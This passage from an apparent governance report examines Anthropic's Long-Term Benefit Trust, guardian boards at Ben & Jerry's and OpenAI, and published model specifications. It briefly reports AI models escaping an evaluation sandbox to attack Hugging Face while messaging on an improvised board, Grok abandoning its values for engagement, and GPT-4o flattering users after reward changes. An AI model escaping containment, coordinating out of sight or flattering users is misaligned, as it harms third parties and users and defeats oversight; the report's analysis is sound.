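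On the first reading, the 70% comes from subtracting the founders' 50.1 points from 85 and dividing the remaining 34.9 by 49.9. Since the founders own about a seventh of Class A, they would need about 65% of the rest. Holders of just over 30% of Class A could save the Trust by voting no. If the rule counts all eligible votes, not only those cast, stockholders who don't vote would also help save it, and small investors often don't vote.

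On any of these readings, the Trust is well protected against outside investors acting alone, but much less so if the founders turn against it. Suppose growth has stalled, a payment for computing is due, and the Trust's directors are blocking a lucrative companion product. The founders propose to end the Trust. Large funds that hold Class A stock have seen the share price fall by half, and the 65% threshold no longer looks hard to reach. The votes to remove this safeguard against commercial pressure would be easiest to find when it is most needed.

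The founders would first have to agree on how to vote the Class F share. If a majority of them cannot, its vote follows the split among Class A holders, and the threshold is 85% of Class A under either reading. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies that Rijo found among the exhibits, so the founders' side has somewhat more Class A votes than their own holdings give them.

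The founders' share expires once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and they can choose to give up control ten years after the offering. If the threshold then depends on Class A alone, outside investors could end the Trust on their own, but only if nearly all of them agreed. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, which would slow efforts to replace the directors elected by stockholders. Anthropic also planned for the loss of the Trust's share. Even if it passed to a holder with no commitment to the mission, directors would have to follow the public benefit provisions, though these leave them a lot of room under PBC law.

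### A majority that took years and lasted weeks

Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was due to elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic revised the legal structure in the meantime. In 2023 it promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, in stages tied to time and funding.

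The Trust appointed directors slowly. It chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024, and later added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. According to Zinner, the Trust gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026. On April 14 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The Trust's choices then filled four of the seven seats for the first time, well within the promised four years.

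Kreps resigned in May, which ended the Trust-elected majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so in practice management could win an evenly divided vote. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October.

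During those months, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking stockholders to approve the special founders' share, and Anthropic prepared the rest of its new structure for the public offering. The Trust's directors may have supported all of it. But although the Trust was entitled to a board majority, its directors held only half of the occupied seats during the largest change to the company's charter and bylaws. Only the trustees could fix this by filling the vacancy. An assessor should therefore count occupied seats as well as authorized ones.

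### How much of the sceptics' case survives

For most of the Trust's existence, outsiders could not check any of this. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The company had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If a modest coalition of investors could dissolve the Trust, trustees might avoid any conflict that would test their power.

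Anthropic called the Trust an experiment. It wanted to avoid a structure that interested parties could easily undo, but also one that nobody could repair if it worked badly. It expected most changes to be agreed between the trustees and either the board or the stockholders. Under what it called a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presented the design as a way to fine-tune the ordinary public benefit corporation.

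The threshold seems to have risen as promised. Before November 2025, according to an automated check Longterm Wiki ran on its own entry, one of two routes required 75% of a defined set of votes, and the other involved majorities among the founders and preferred stockholders. This is a weak source, but it is consistent with a rise to the 85% reported in 2026.

The answer did not address the secrecy. In early October 2026, loops read the charter and found no provision that let stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. The power to dismantle the Trust therefore had to be in its own agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement that might have bound the Trust's choice of directors was not public either. As late as October 22, when investors were already meeting with the company about the offering, Bilanz's *Wer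 bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German edition of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed.

Four days later Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its registration statement. The sceptics had been right that stockholders can end the Trust against its will and that the public could not judge how easily. They were wrong if they thought investors could do it alone, at least while the founders' share exists. The filing also revealed the employee check on the designated director, which may limit the Trust more often than termination does. An assessor can now check which of the three readings is correct by looking up how the agreement defines the votes that count.

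Anthropic released these documents only because it was selling shares to the public. It could have published them in 2023 at almost no cost. Instead, for three years it asked people to rely on the Trust without letting them read what powers it had. A developer that sets up a similar body has no good reason to withhold its governing documents.

### What the Trust has done, and whether it reaches the constitution

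Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's commitments. The trustees have elected directors, chosen new trustees and given advice, but there is no public record of them saying no, such as by removing a director or stopping a product.

Two of their choices, Narasimhan and Liddell, have some influence over safety. According to KSL, the two made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the October filing, and Hastings was the lead independent director. These positions are useful for asking difficult questions, though it is unclear from the committee's name whether its work includes users' everyday well-being.

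The trustees also reportedly advised Anthropic on limiting the release of Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find security flaws. Advice can sway an undecided executive, but the founders had their own reasons for caution, and nothing public shows that they would have released the model more widely without the Trust. The episode therefore doesn't answer the fourth part of the test. It also concerned cyberattacks, which are much closer to the extreme events of the 2023 design than anything in the account of goods is.

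Accounts of the Trust's formal powers differ. Bilanz says it can block important decisions. The 2023 announcement describes a weaker power, a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. In the charter, loops found two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to their directors, who can vote against the action. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the registration statement explicitly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and setting strategy. Most likely, the Trust can block a decision only through the directors it elects.

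The Trust's connection to Claude's constitution is indirect. Trustees elect directors, directors oversee executives, and executives and their staff decide what the constitution contains and how to train Claude on it. The published descriptions of the Trust's notice rights do not mention changes to the constitution.

Suppose a maker of companion apps offered Anthropic a large contract if Claude stopped encouraging lonely users to seek out other people. Staff could rewrite the relevant passage in an afternoon. The trustees might learn of it from a director, a departing employee or a newspaper. If they objected, they could press their directors to raise it at the next board meeting. Four votes would be enough to reverse the change, if all four seats were filled and all four directors agreed. If the designated director sided with management, the trustees could try to replace that director, and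 the nominating committee could send the matter to the employees. By then Anthropic might have been selling a new model trained on the revised text for months.

A determined Trust could still prevail, because a board majority can replace the chief executive. That power is a serious safeguard if the company abandons its mission altogether, but it is poorly suited to stopping a small, profitable edit to the constitution. The 2023 design lets the trustees and the board change the arrangement by agreement, so they could easily narrow this gap by adding any weakening of the constitution's protections for users to the list of actions that require advance notice.

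## What happened when mission guardians used their powers

No public record shows Anthropic's trustees overruling management, so evidence of what happens when guardians do that has to come from other companies. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's defied the company's owner in 2021, and OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive in 2023, but both boards lost. OpenAI's current guardians have used their powers more quietly since October 2025.

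### Ben & Jerry's directors against Unilever

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed not to control the ice cream maker's board. Nine of the eleven seats belonged to independent directors who elected their own successors. As Fried and Reiter explain, these directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. They could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand, and they decided where Ben & Jerry's charitable money went. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran operations and finance and was ultimately in charge of all the staff.

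The two sides argued in private for two decades. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the plant open. This account comes from a lawsuit the directors later filed, so it favors them. If it is accurate, Unilever gave up a saving after the directors objected. But Unilever might also have feared bad publicity in Vermont, so the case remains unresolved under the four-part test.

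The public fight was about Israel. In July 2020 the directors told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements beyond the country's 1967 borders. A partial withdrawal was difficult because Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers based on where they live. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Avi Zinger's license to make and sell its ice cream in Israel when the license expired at the end of 2022.

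The directors did not even control the wording of that announcement. The chief executive added a sentence promising that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had to send their own statement to NBC News because the people who ran the website worked for the chief executive.

Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. The boycott cannot account for all of that. Unilever reported disappointing results at about the same time, and the initial drop was due to rising commodity prices, according to a headline that Fried and Reiter cite for it. They also list the departure of Unilever's chief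 executive among the consequences, but the Reuters headline they cite for it mentions a "GSK debacle" and an activist investor.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued Unilever on July 5, after the transfer had closed. That December they won some concessions, including $5 million for human rights groups and a promise to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. A later amendment set the almond purchases at $2 million a year for at least ten years. The two sides soon disagreed about which groups should get the money, and the directors sued again in 2024.

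Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in late 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

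### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had far more legal power in 2023 than Ben & Jerry's directors ever had. They ran a nonprofit that fully controlled the business despite Microsoft's 49% stake. Investors had received a written warning to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

On Friday, November 17, the board told Sam Altman in a video call that it was removing him as chief executive and as a director. Its public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the announcement.

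Microsoft, the venture firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's senior managers then pressed the board to reverse its decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. On Sunday the board named a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft responded by offering Altman and colleagues a research team of their own.

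By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the firing, and Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive. On Wednesday the board gave in and brought Altman back. Every remaining director except Adam D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft soon gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

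The directors lost because most of OpenAI's value depended on employees who could leave, and a rich partner had offered to hire them. No court or shareholder vote overruled the board. Employees paid partly in equity also had a financial reason to want Altman back, though they might have signed the same letter out of loyalty and anger at a decision the board had barely explained.

The record doesn't establish that the board and Altman clashed over revenue, so this isn't clearly a case of money overriding the mission. Press accounts mention worries that Altman was commercializing products too fast, the board learning of ChatGPT's release only afterward, a dispute over a director's research paper criticizing OpenAI's approach to safety, and personal friction. None identifies a profitable product that the directors were trying to stop. The episode does show that a board with complete legal control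 can be unable to enforce a decision for even a week.

### What the attorneys general preserved

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed making its nonprofit a large shareholder with no control over the business. It also proposed removing the limit on investors' profits. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the limit.

Delaware's attorney general could object because OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit there, and California's because the nonprofit operates there. After talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but it still removed the profit limit, as investors had asked. Preserving the nonprofit's role as guardian was a real achievement for the officials, though no public evidence shows that it cost OpenAI any money.

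The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the terms, which took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new public benefit corporation and can remove them. The corporation needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements.

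The Foundation also keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

These terms can be undone. The Foundation's directors may give up the shares that confer control, and the memorandum ends if OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote the guardian paper with Idan Reiter, told Gioino that it would not be surprising for OpenAI to ask for changes if its structure lowered the price of a share offering.

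Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has a large financial stake in the company it oversees. It received about 26% of the PBC, a stake that Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. A refusal that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned in March to spend over the following year.

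### Whether "safety and security" includes a lonely user

OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". If that phrase includes everyday well-being, users have unusually strong protection. If it means only severe harm, directors' decisions about flattery, dependence and isolation fall under their ordinary duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests.

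The memorandum doesn't define the phrase. It comes closest by saying that the rule covers all decisions members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role. This is circular, since the committee's job is to oversee safety and security, but it could help users. If the committee decided that a model's effect on friendships was a safety matter, the directors would have some basis for treating it as one.

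Other evidence supports a broad reading. The memorandum commits OpenAI to keep reducing "risks to teens and others", so the officials had harm to individual users in mind. OpenAI published its work on emotional reliance and mental health emergencies as an addendum to a system card, a document mainly about a model's safety. The committee can also act on risks below the company's thresholds, so its authority isn't limited to catastrophic risks.

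I find the narrow reading more convincing for ordinary well-being. The promise about teens, which is in a separate paragraph from the committee's powers, requires OpenAI to "continue" taking measures but sets no standard for them. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", which covers a flattering model more clearly than notifications or advertising. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) refers to a "public safety mission" and safety and security issues involving OpenAI's technology. Neither document mentions flattery, loneliness or whether people would endorse their use of the product on reflection.

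The phrase plainly covers a model that helps someone build a weapon, and very probably covers one that encourages a suicidal user. It probably doesn't cover a model that leads a million adults to see their friends a little less often, unless the committee decides that it does. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The contract that gives the committee its approval right might settle the question, but it is not public.

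Even the broad reading has a drawback. On safety questions, directors may not consider "any other interest" besides the mission. That excludes both stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people affected, which an ordinary PBC board must weigh. Users would then count only as part of "all of humanity".

### What the committee has done with its power

When the deal became public, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying that nothing showed the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged in May 2026, when Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He also said that its questions and data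 requests had held up releases "many other times", and that the company had not pushed back.

Those delays are the best public evidence that a guardian at an AI company has affected a product, but they are hard to assess. Kolter's testimony, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, does not include the models involved or the delays' dates, lengths or reasons. A two-week wait for more data would cost much less than canceling a product. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that management would have waited anyway. The delays remain unresolved under the four-part test, and nothing connects them to users' well-being.

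The committee also appears to have little help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to support its oversight of the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Committee members are part-time directors who would have to rely largely on the company for information about it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit's committee can stop a release.

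In early September 2026 the Foundation and PBC boards had the same members except for Kolter. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards and run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The overlap matters because the Foundation's main power is to replace the PBC's directors, and people seldom vote to replace themselves. Dual membership doesn't prove that a director will favor revenue.

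A serious failure that summer tested the committee in its own area of responsibility. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since May, and OpenAI took a week to realize its models were responsible for the attack. OpenAI later announced that the committee would oversee its investigation. Outsiders still do not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

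The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the attack, names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the PBC. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. These allegations have not been proven. California had insisted on keeping the Foundation as a guardian, and now accuses it of breaking the law together with the company it oversees.

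On September 9 OpenAI added Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, to the Foundation's board and the committee. Christiano does not sit on the PBC's board, so his appointment gave the Foundation two directors out of eleven who serve only on its own board, about six weeks before the attorneys general's deadline for having two. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard published a year after the deal, concludes that the Foundation met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

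Christiano brings expertise the committee needed, though mostly on severe risks. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 15% risk over three years that people catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI. The statement does not mention dependence or loneliness. A committee focused on that risk may reasonably spend little time on whether ChatGPT flatters people, which is a good reason to have someone else oversee flattery.

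The memorandum also requires the PBC to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026. If the year is counted from the restructuring, the first report was due in late October. An assessor should check whether it appeared and whether it describes anything the committee stopped or changed.

### The argument that insulated guardians do harm

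People usually worry that mission guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and staff all press them not to act. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may take drastic action that hurts investors and sets back the guardians' own cause. They see this risk in guardians who are "fully insulated", meaning that investors cannot remove them, as at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Such guardians answer to nobody, and their goal is too open-ended for rewards to be tied to achieving it.

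In Fried and Reiter's account, mission guardians twice used their powers and failed to get what they wanted. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to stop sales of the ice cream in Israel, but Zinger ended up with permanent rights to sell it there. OpenAI's directors apparently wanted a safer company, but they lost their seats and Altman stayed. Sutskever and Murati, whom press accounts describe as among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to found competitors.

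A large majority of Anthropic's shareholders can end its Trust. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and see it as a remedy. They expect guardians who can lose their position to avoid unreasonable fights. If investors strongly dislike a plan, Fried told Gioino, "I expect the guardians will back off".

The argument identifies a real danger, but its evidence is limited. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission can sharply conflict with profit. The two with fully insulated guardians both had a crisis. Ben & Jerry's had operated for about twenty years before its crisis, and outsiders would have difficulty counting any private successes in that time, such as the Waterbury plant. Fried also discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

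The claim that guardians achieved the opposite of their aims is weaker than it first appears. Zinger had sold the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s and would presumably have continued if the directors had done nothing. The directors did lose the chance to refuse renewal later, but they also secured almond purchases worth at least $20 million over ten years. At OpenAI, Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so it is hard to blame their later departures simply on the attempt to remove him.

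The guardians' motives are also uncertain. Fried and Reiter concede that OpenAI's directors may have fired Altman for reasons unrelated to safety, and that Ben & Jerry's directors may have been pursuing personal politics. If so, choosing guardians well and limiting their mandate may matter more than making them removable. Ben & Jerry's governing documents described a "nonpartisan" mission concerned with issues such as sustainability and family farms, but the directors took a position on one of the world's most divisive conflicts.

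My main objection to the remedy is that investors are likely to object when guardians put the mission ahead of revenue. Guardians who back down whenever investors object can block only the products investors don't much want. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the termination power makes guardians less able to pursue the mission. They expect investors not to use it when humanity is really at risk, partly for fear of public anger or government intervention. Investors would be much less restrained in a dispute over a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking, because few newspapers would report that trustees had been dismissed over engagement.

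Elise-Aimee van den Hoek, then a law student at New York University, took a more favorable view of formal control in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (2025). The paper compared ways of protecting a company's social purpose and found the independent directors' hold on Ben & Jerry's board "surprisingly resilient". The directors' control worked much better than contractual promises about how the owner would behave. Profit caps, general veto rights and mission statements gave limited practical protection.

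The two conclusions partly answer different questions. Fried and Reiter ask who won a particular fight, while van den Hoek asks which arrangement preserved a company's mission under an owner with other priorities. A board can lose badly over Israel even if it spent twenty years making it harder for the owner to abandon the company's character. But van den Hoek wrote in spring 2025, before Magnum changed the bylaws. The directors' control now seems to have been resilient only while the owner could not, or did not try to, change who was eligible to serve.

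Van den Hoek ranks control of board seats above vetoes as a way to protect a mission. If that ranking is right, the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors should be its most valuable safeguard, but filling both boards with nearly the same people wastes much of that value.

### Signs that a guardian's power is usable

Most of these can be checked before any conflict arises:

- The guardian can stop one release, setting or feature. A 60-day hold on a single feature gives staff and investors much less to fight about than the dismissal of a chief executive.
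- Its written mandate names everyday well-being. Adding "dependence, manipulation and isolation" to the Safety and Security Committee's remit would remove most of the doubt about its scope.
- It has its own staff, budget and lawyer, and hears of problems from people whose careers do not depend on the chief executive. Ask for the number of full-time staff, since a promise of "support" could mean one borrowed assistant.
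- Its members can afford to say no. They do not also run the company, sell to it, buy heavily from it or hope to work there.
- Nobody else can change who may serve. Look for term limits, codes of conduct and changes in board size that management or the owner could impose.
- Engineers would carry out its order if the chief executive objected. Ask who can withdraw a model from the product, and whether that person has written instructions to obey the guardian.
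- It can publish its reasons without management's permission. Employees are more likely to accept a costly decision if they can read the evidence on the day it is made.
- An outside official can make it act if it neglects its duty, and has enough staff and information to notice the neglect.
- It has won at least once against a recorded objection. The best evidence would be a dated memo from management forecasting the lost revenue, followed by the guardian's refusal and a product that stayed off the market.

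## Publishing the value specification for outside criticism

A mission guardian can object only to changes it hears about, and Anthropic has not announced any duty to warn its trustees before it edits Claude's constitution. When a developer publishes its value specification, anyone can check it for changes. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, though there is little independent guidance on how to write them.

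Publishing an account of human goods can protect it from quiet changes, because anyone who kept an earlier copy can compare the two. If the developer has written that flattery is bad, a critic who catches its model flattering people can quote the text instead of having to argue the point. Similarly, an engineer whose manager wants a more flattering model can point to a rule the company has announced to its customers, which is safer than objecting on personal grounds alone.

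OpenAI gives similar reasons for publishing the Model Spec. It argues that publishing it lets people judge whether an odd response is a mistake or what the company intended. Anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and dozens of people have written parts of it, so a manager who wanted to weaken a passage to please a customer would probably have to do so in front of many colleagues.

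### What four developers publish

OpenAI gives outsiders the most material to examine. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* put the February 2025 edition in the public domain, so anyone may copy and republish it. The company also keeps an archive of released editions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The archive starts with the second edition, released on February 12, 2025, so readers have to look elsewhere for the first, from May 2024.

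OpenAI's reasons for changing its specification are harder to find than the changes. In February 2025 it said that it would no longer write a blog post for every update. The October 2026 edition had one, but Mowshowitz quotes a typical line from the accompanying changelog, "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle," which gives no reason for the change.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) covers the models behind ChatGPT and those that OpenAI sells to developers. In it, the company also promised further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behavior by other means, such as a system message, a standing instruction that the company places ahead of a conversation.

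OpenAI collects comments through feedback forms and a program called collective alignment, and it credited public input for several improvements in September 2025. In October 2026 it asked readers where they disagreed with the new edition, according to Constantin. Showing that a particular comment had an effect is harder. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz suggested splitting the first edition's rule on dangerous information into separate rules for catastrophic weapons and self-harm. By October 2025 the Spec had a separate section on self-harm. OpenAI may have acted on that suggestion, on someone else's, or on its own plans. A public log matching comments with decisions would show which.

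Anthropic's first constitution, published in 2023, was a list of principles drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026 the company replaced the list with a long essay that names its lead authors and explains its reasoning. The Decoder reports that Anthropic consulted experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and asked earlier versions of Claude for comments. Askell and colleagues thank their external reviewers only as a group, so readers can't tell whether, for example, a psychologist objected to the passage on emotional support and Anthropic overruled the objection.

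The constitution applies to Anthropic's regular, publicly available models. Models that Anthropic trains for specialized uses can be exempt, which matters because a large customer might order one. An assessor should ask Anthropic which models are exempt and whether any of them interact with the public.

Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These provisions concern control of the model more than its effect on users' lives.

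Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans a revision to guide development from 2027. This order is good because critics can object before any model is trained on the text. The revision will be the first chance to see whether Microsoft acts on criticism. The code is for Microsoft's own models, so it would not cover other developers' models that Microsoft has used in its Copilot assistant.

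Elon Musk's xAI published much less in 2025. That May, after an unauthorized change made its Grok chatbot bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a finished model. These don't show what the company trained the model to value. In July, Grok's account on the social network X posted praise of Hitler. xAI said the underlying model had not changed and blamed instructions in a separate piece of code, which it said had led Grok to ignore its core values to keep replies engaging.

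### What the texts have promised about flattery, dependence and engagement

The table shows the passages most relevant to users' well-being in successive editions. Most of the dates and reasons given for the Model Spec come from OpenAI's release notes.

| Edition | What it added or changed | Occasion or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution, 2023 | Training should favor the answer "least intended to build a relationship with the user" | First published list of principles |
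| Model Spec, February 2025 | The model "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything (like a sycophant)" | Second release of the Spec |
| Model Spec, September 2025 | A new section, "No other objectives", on optimizing for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" | Stronger guardrails as models began to act as agents |
| Model Spec, October 2025 | A root-level section against encouraging isolation or "emotional reliance on the assistant" | Stronger guidance on well-being |
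| Model Spec, December 2025 | For teenagers, the model should make clear that AI "cannot replace real-world care" | OpenAI was building experiences for teenage users |
| Constitution, January 2026 | Claude should not "actively optimize for engagement or reliance" | Broad principles should help Claude judge new situations |
| Model Spec, August 2026 | Clearer principles on "appropriate relational interactions for teens" | Appeared with a post on ChatGPT for teens |
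| Model Spec, October 2026 | Most style rules go, and style adapts to what people prefer | More capable models need to understand values, not only instructions |

Up to August 2026, OpenAI's changes to these passages mostly added protection. The principles for teenagers came with products for teenagers, and the September 2025 rules for agents came after the launch of ChatGPT Agent. These changes followed commercial decisions, but they restricted the products. OpenAI added the section on emotional reliance in the same month that its agreement with California's attorney general took effect, so pressure from officials may have contributed. OpenAI's stated reasons do not include revenue, but a company would be unlikely to mention revenue even if it had played a part.

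Anthropic loosened its position on one point. In 2023 it favored the answer that did least to build a relationship, but the 2026 constitution lets Claude offer emotional support and be engaging in the way a trusted person is. A company that sells subscriptions could gain from that change. Anthropic's stated reason, as quoted by Fortune, was that models should apply broad principles and not "mechanically follow specific rules." This is plausible here because a chatbot that avoided any hint of a relationship would serve a grieving person badly. The 2026 constitution also added the sentence against optimizing for engagement. Readers cannot tell from the published text which consideration mattered more.

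OpenAI's change to style in October 2026 is the one most open to abuse. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), which relies on the public changelog, reports that style should now follow users' preferences more closely. Many people like praise, so the change could allow more flattery if OpenAI counts praise as style. The company kept a stronger default for substance. According to Newsroom America, the model should approach questions objectively and should not infer that people want a particular perspective merely from a guess about what they want to hear. That default clearly applies to an opinion on someone's business plan, but it may not apply to an opening line that calls the question brilliant.

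### How to compare two editions

Mowshowitz's review of the October 2026 Spec shows the basic method. Instead of rereading the whole text, Mowshowitz worked from a document that marked the differences between the old and new editions. OpenAI had moved and reworded so many passages that most differences were minor. A reader who cares mainly about well-being can narrow the search:

1. **Save both editions with their dates.** OpenAI's archive has the files. For Anthropic, keep a copy of your own, because the company calls the constitution a living document.
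2. **Run a file-comparison program, then search both texts for word stems.** Try "flatter", "sycophan", "relian", "isolat", "engag", "companion" and "revenue". If the company moved a passage to a new heading, the program may show a deletion and an unrelated addition, but a search will find it in both places.
3. **Write down each passage's level of authority.** In OpenAI's system, only an explicit instruction can change a user-level default, while the model can set aside a guideline on the strength of hints. If OpenAI made its rule against flattery a guideline, the model could treat a user's evident fondness for praise as permission.
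4. **Mark every change in force.** "Never" may have become "avoid", a hard example may have disappeared, or a new exception may let business customers opt out.
5. **Look up the stated reason, then list the company's launches, contracts and price changes for three months on either side.** OpenAI usually writes the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, so the product that explains an edit may not be public yet.
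6. **Ask what a customer could order now that it could not order before.** This separates real concessions from tidying.

The side-effects rule shows why the last step matters. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus, Anthropic's model, judged that moving the rule to user level made no practical difference, given what users could already do, even though the move looks like a serious weakening. "Respect real-world ties" is a good passage to practice on. A reader can check whether its protections are still at root level in the edition of October 29, 2026.

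### The rule against flattery in April 2025

The GPT-4o episode is the best-documented case of a model breaking a published rule about what is good for users. OpenAI had published its rule against sycophancy about ten weeks before the episode began. The same passage allowed the model to push back politely when a request went against the user's best interests.

That spring OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and the reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but combining them caused problems. Training favors the answer with the highest total reward, so adding a new signal reduces the influence of the existing ones.

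Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favors the honest answer, but once user approval makes up more than 37.5% of the total, training favors the flattering one, even though nobody set out to reward flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not give its own. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal," which had been limiting sycophancy.

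OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. In A/B tests, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off," as Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*. None of OpenAI's launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, so the testers had only their impression to weigh against the favorable results. OpenAI released the update on April 25.

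ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and many soon posted examples of it applauding bad ideas. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to curb the flattery. The next day, it began restoring the previous version of the model.

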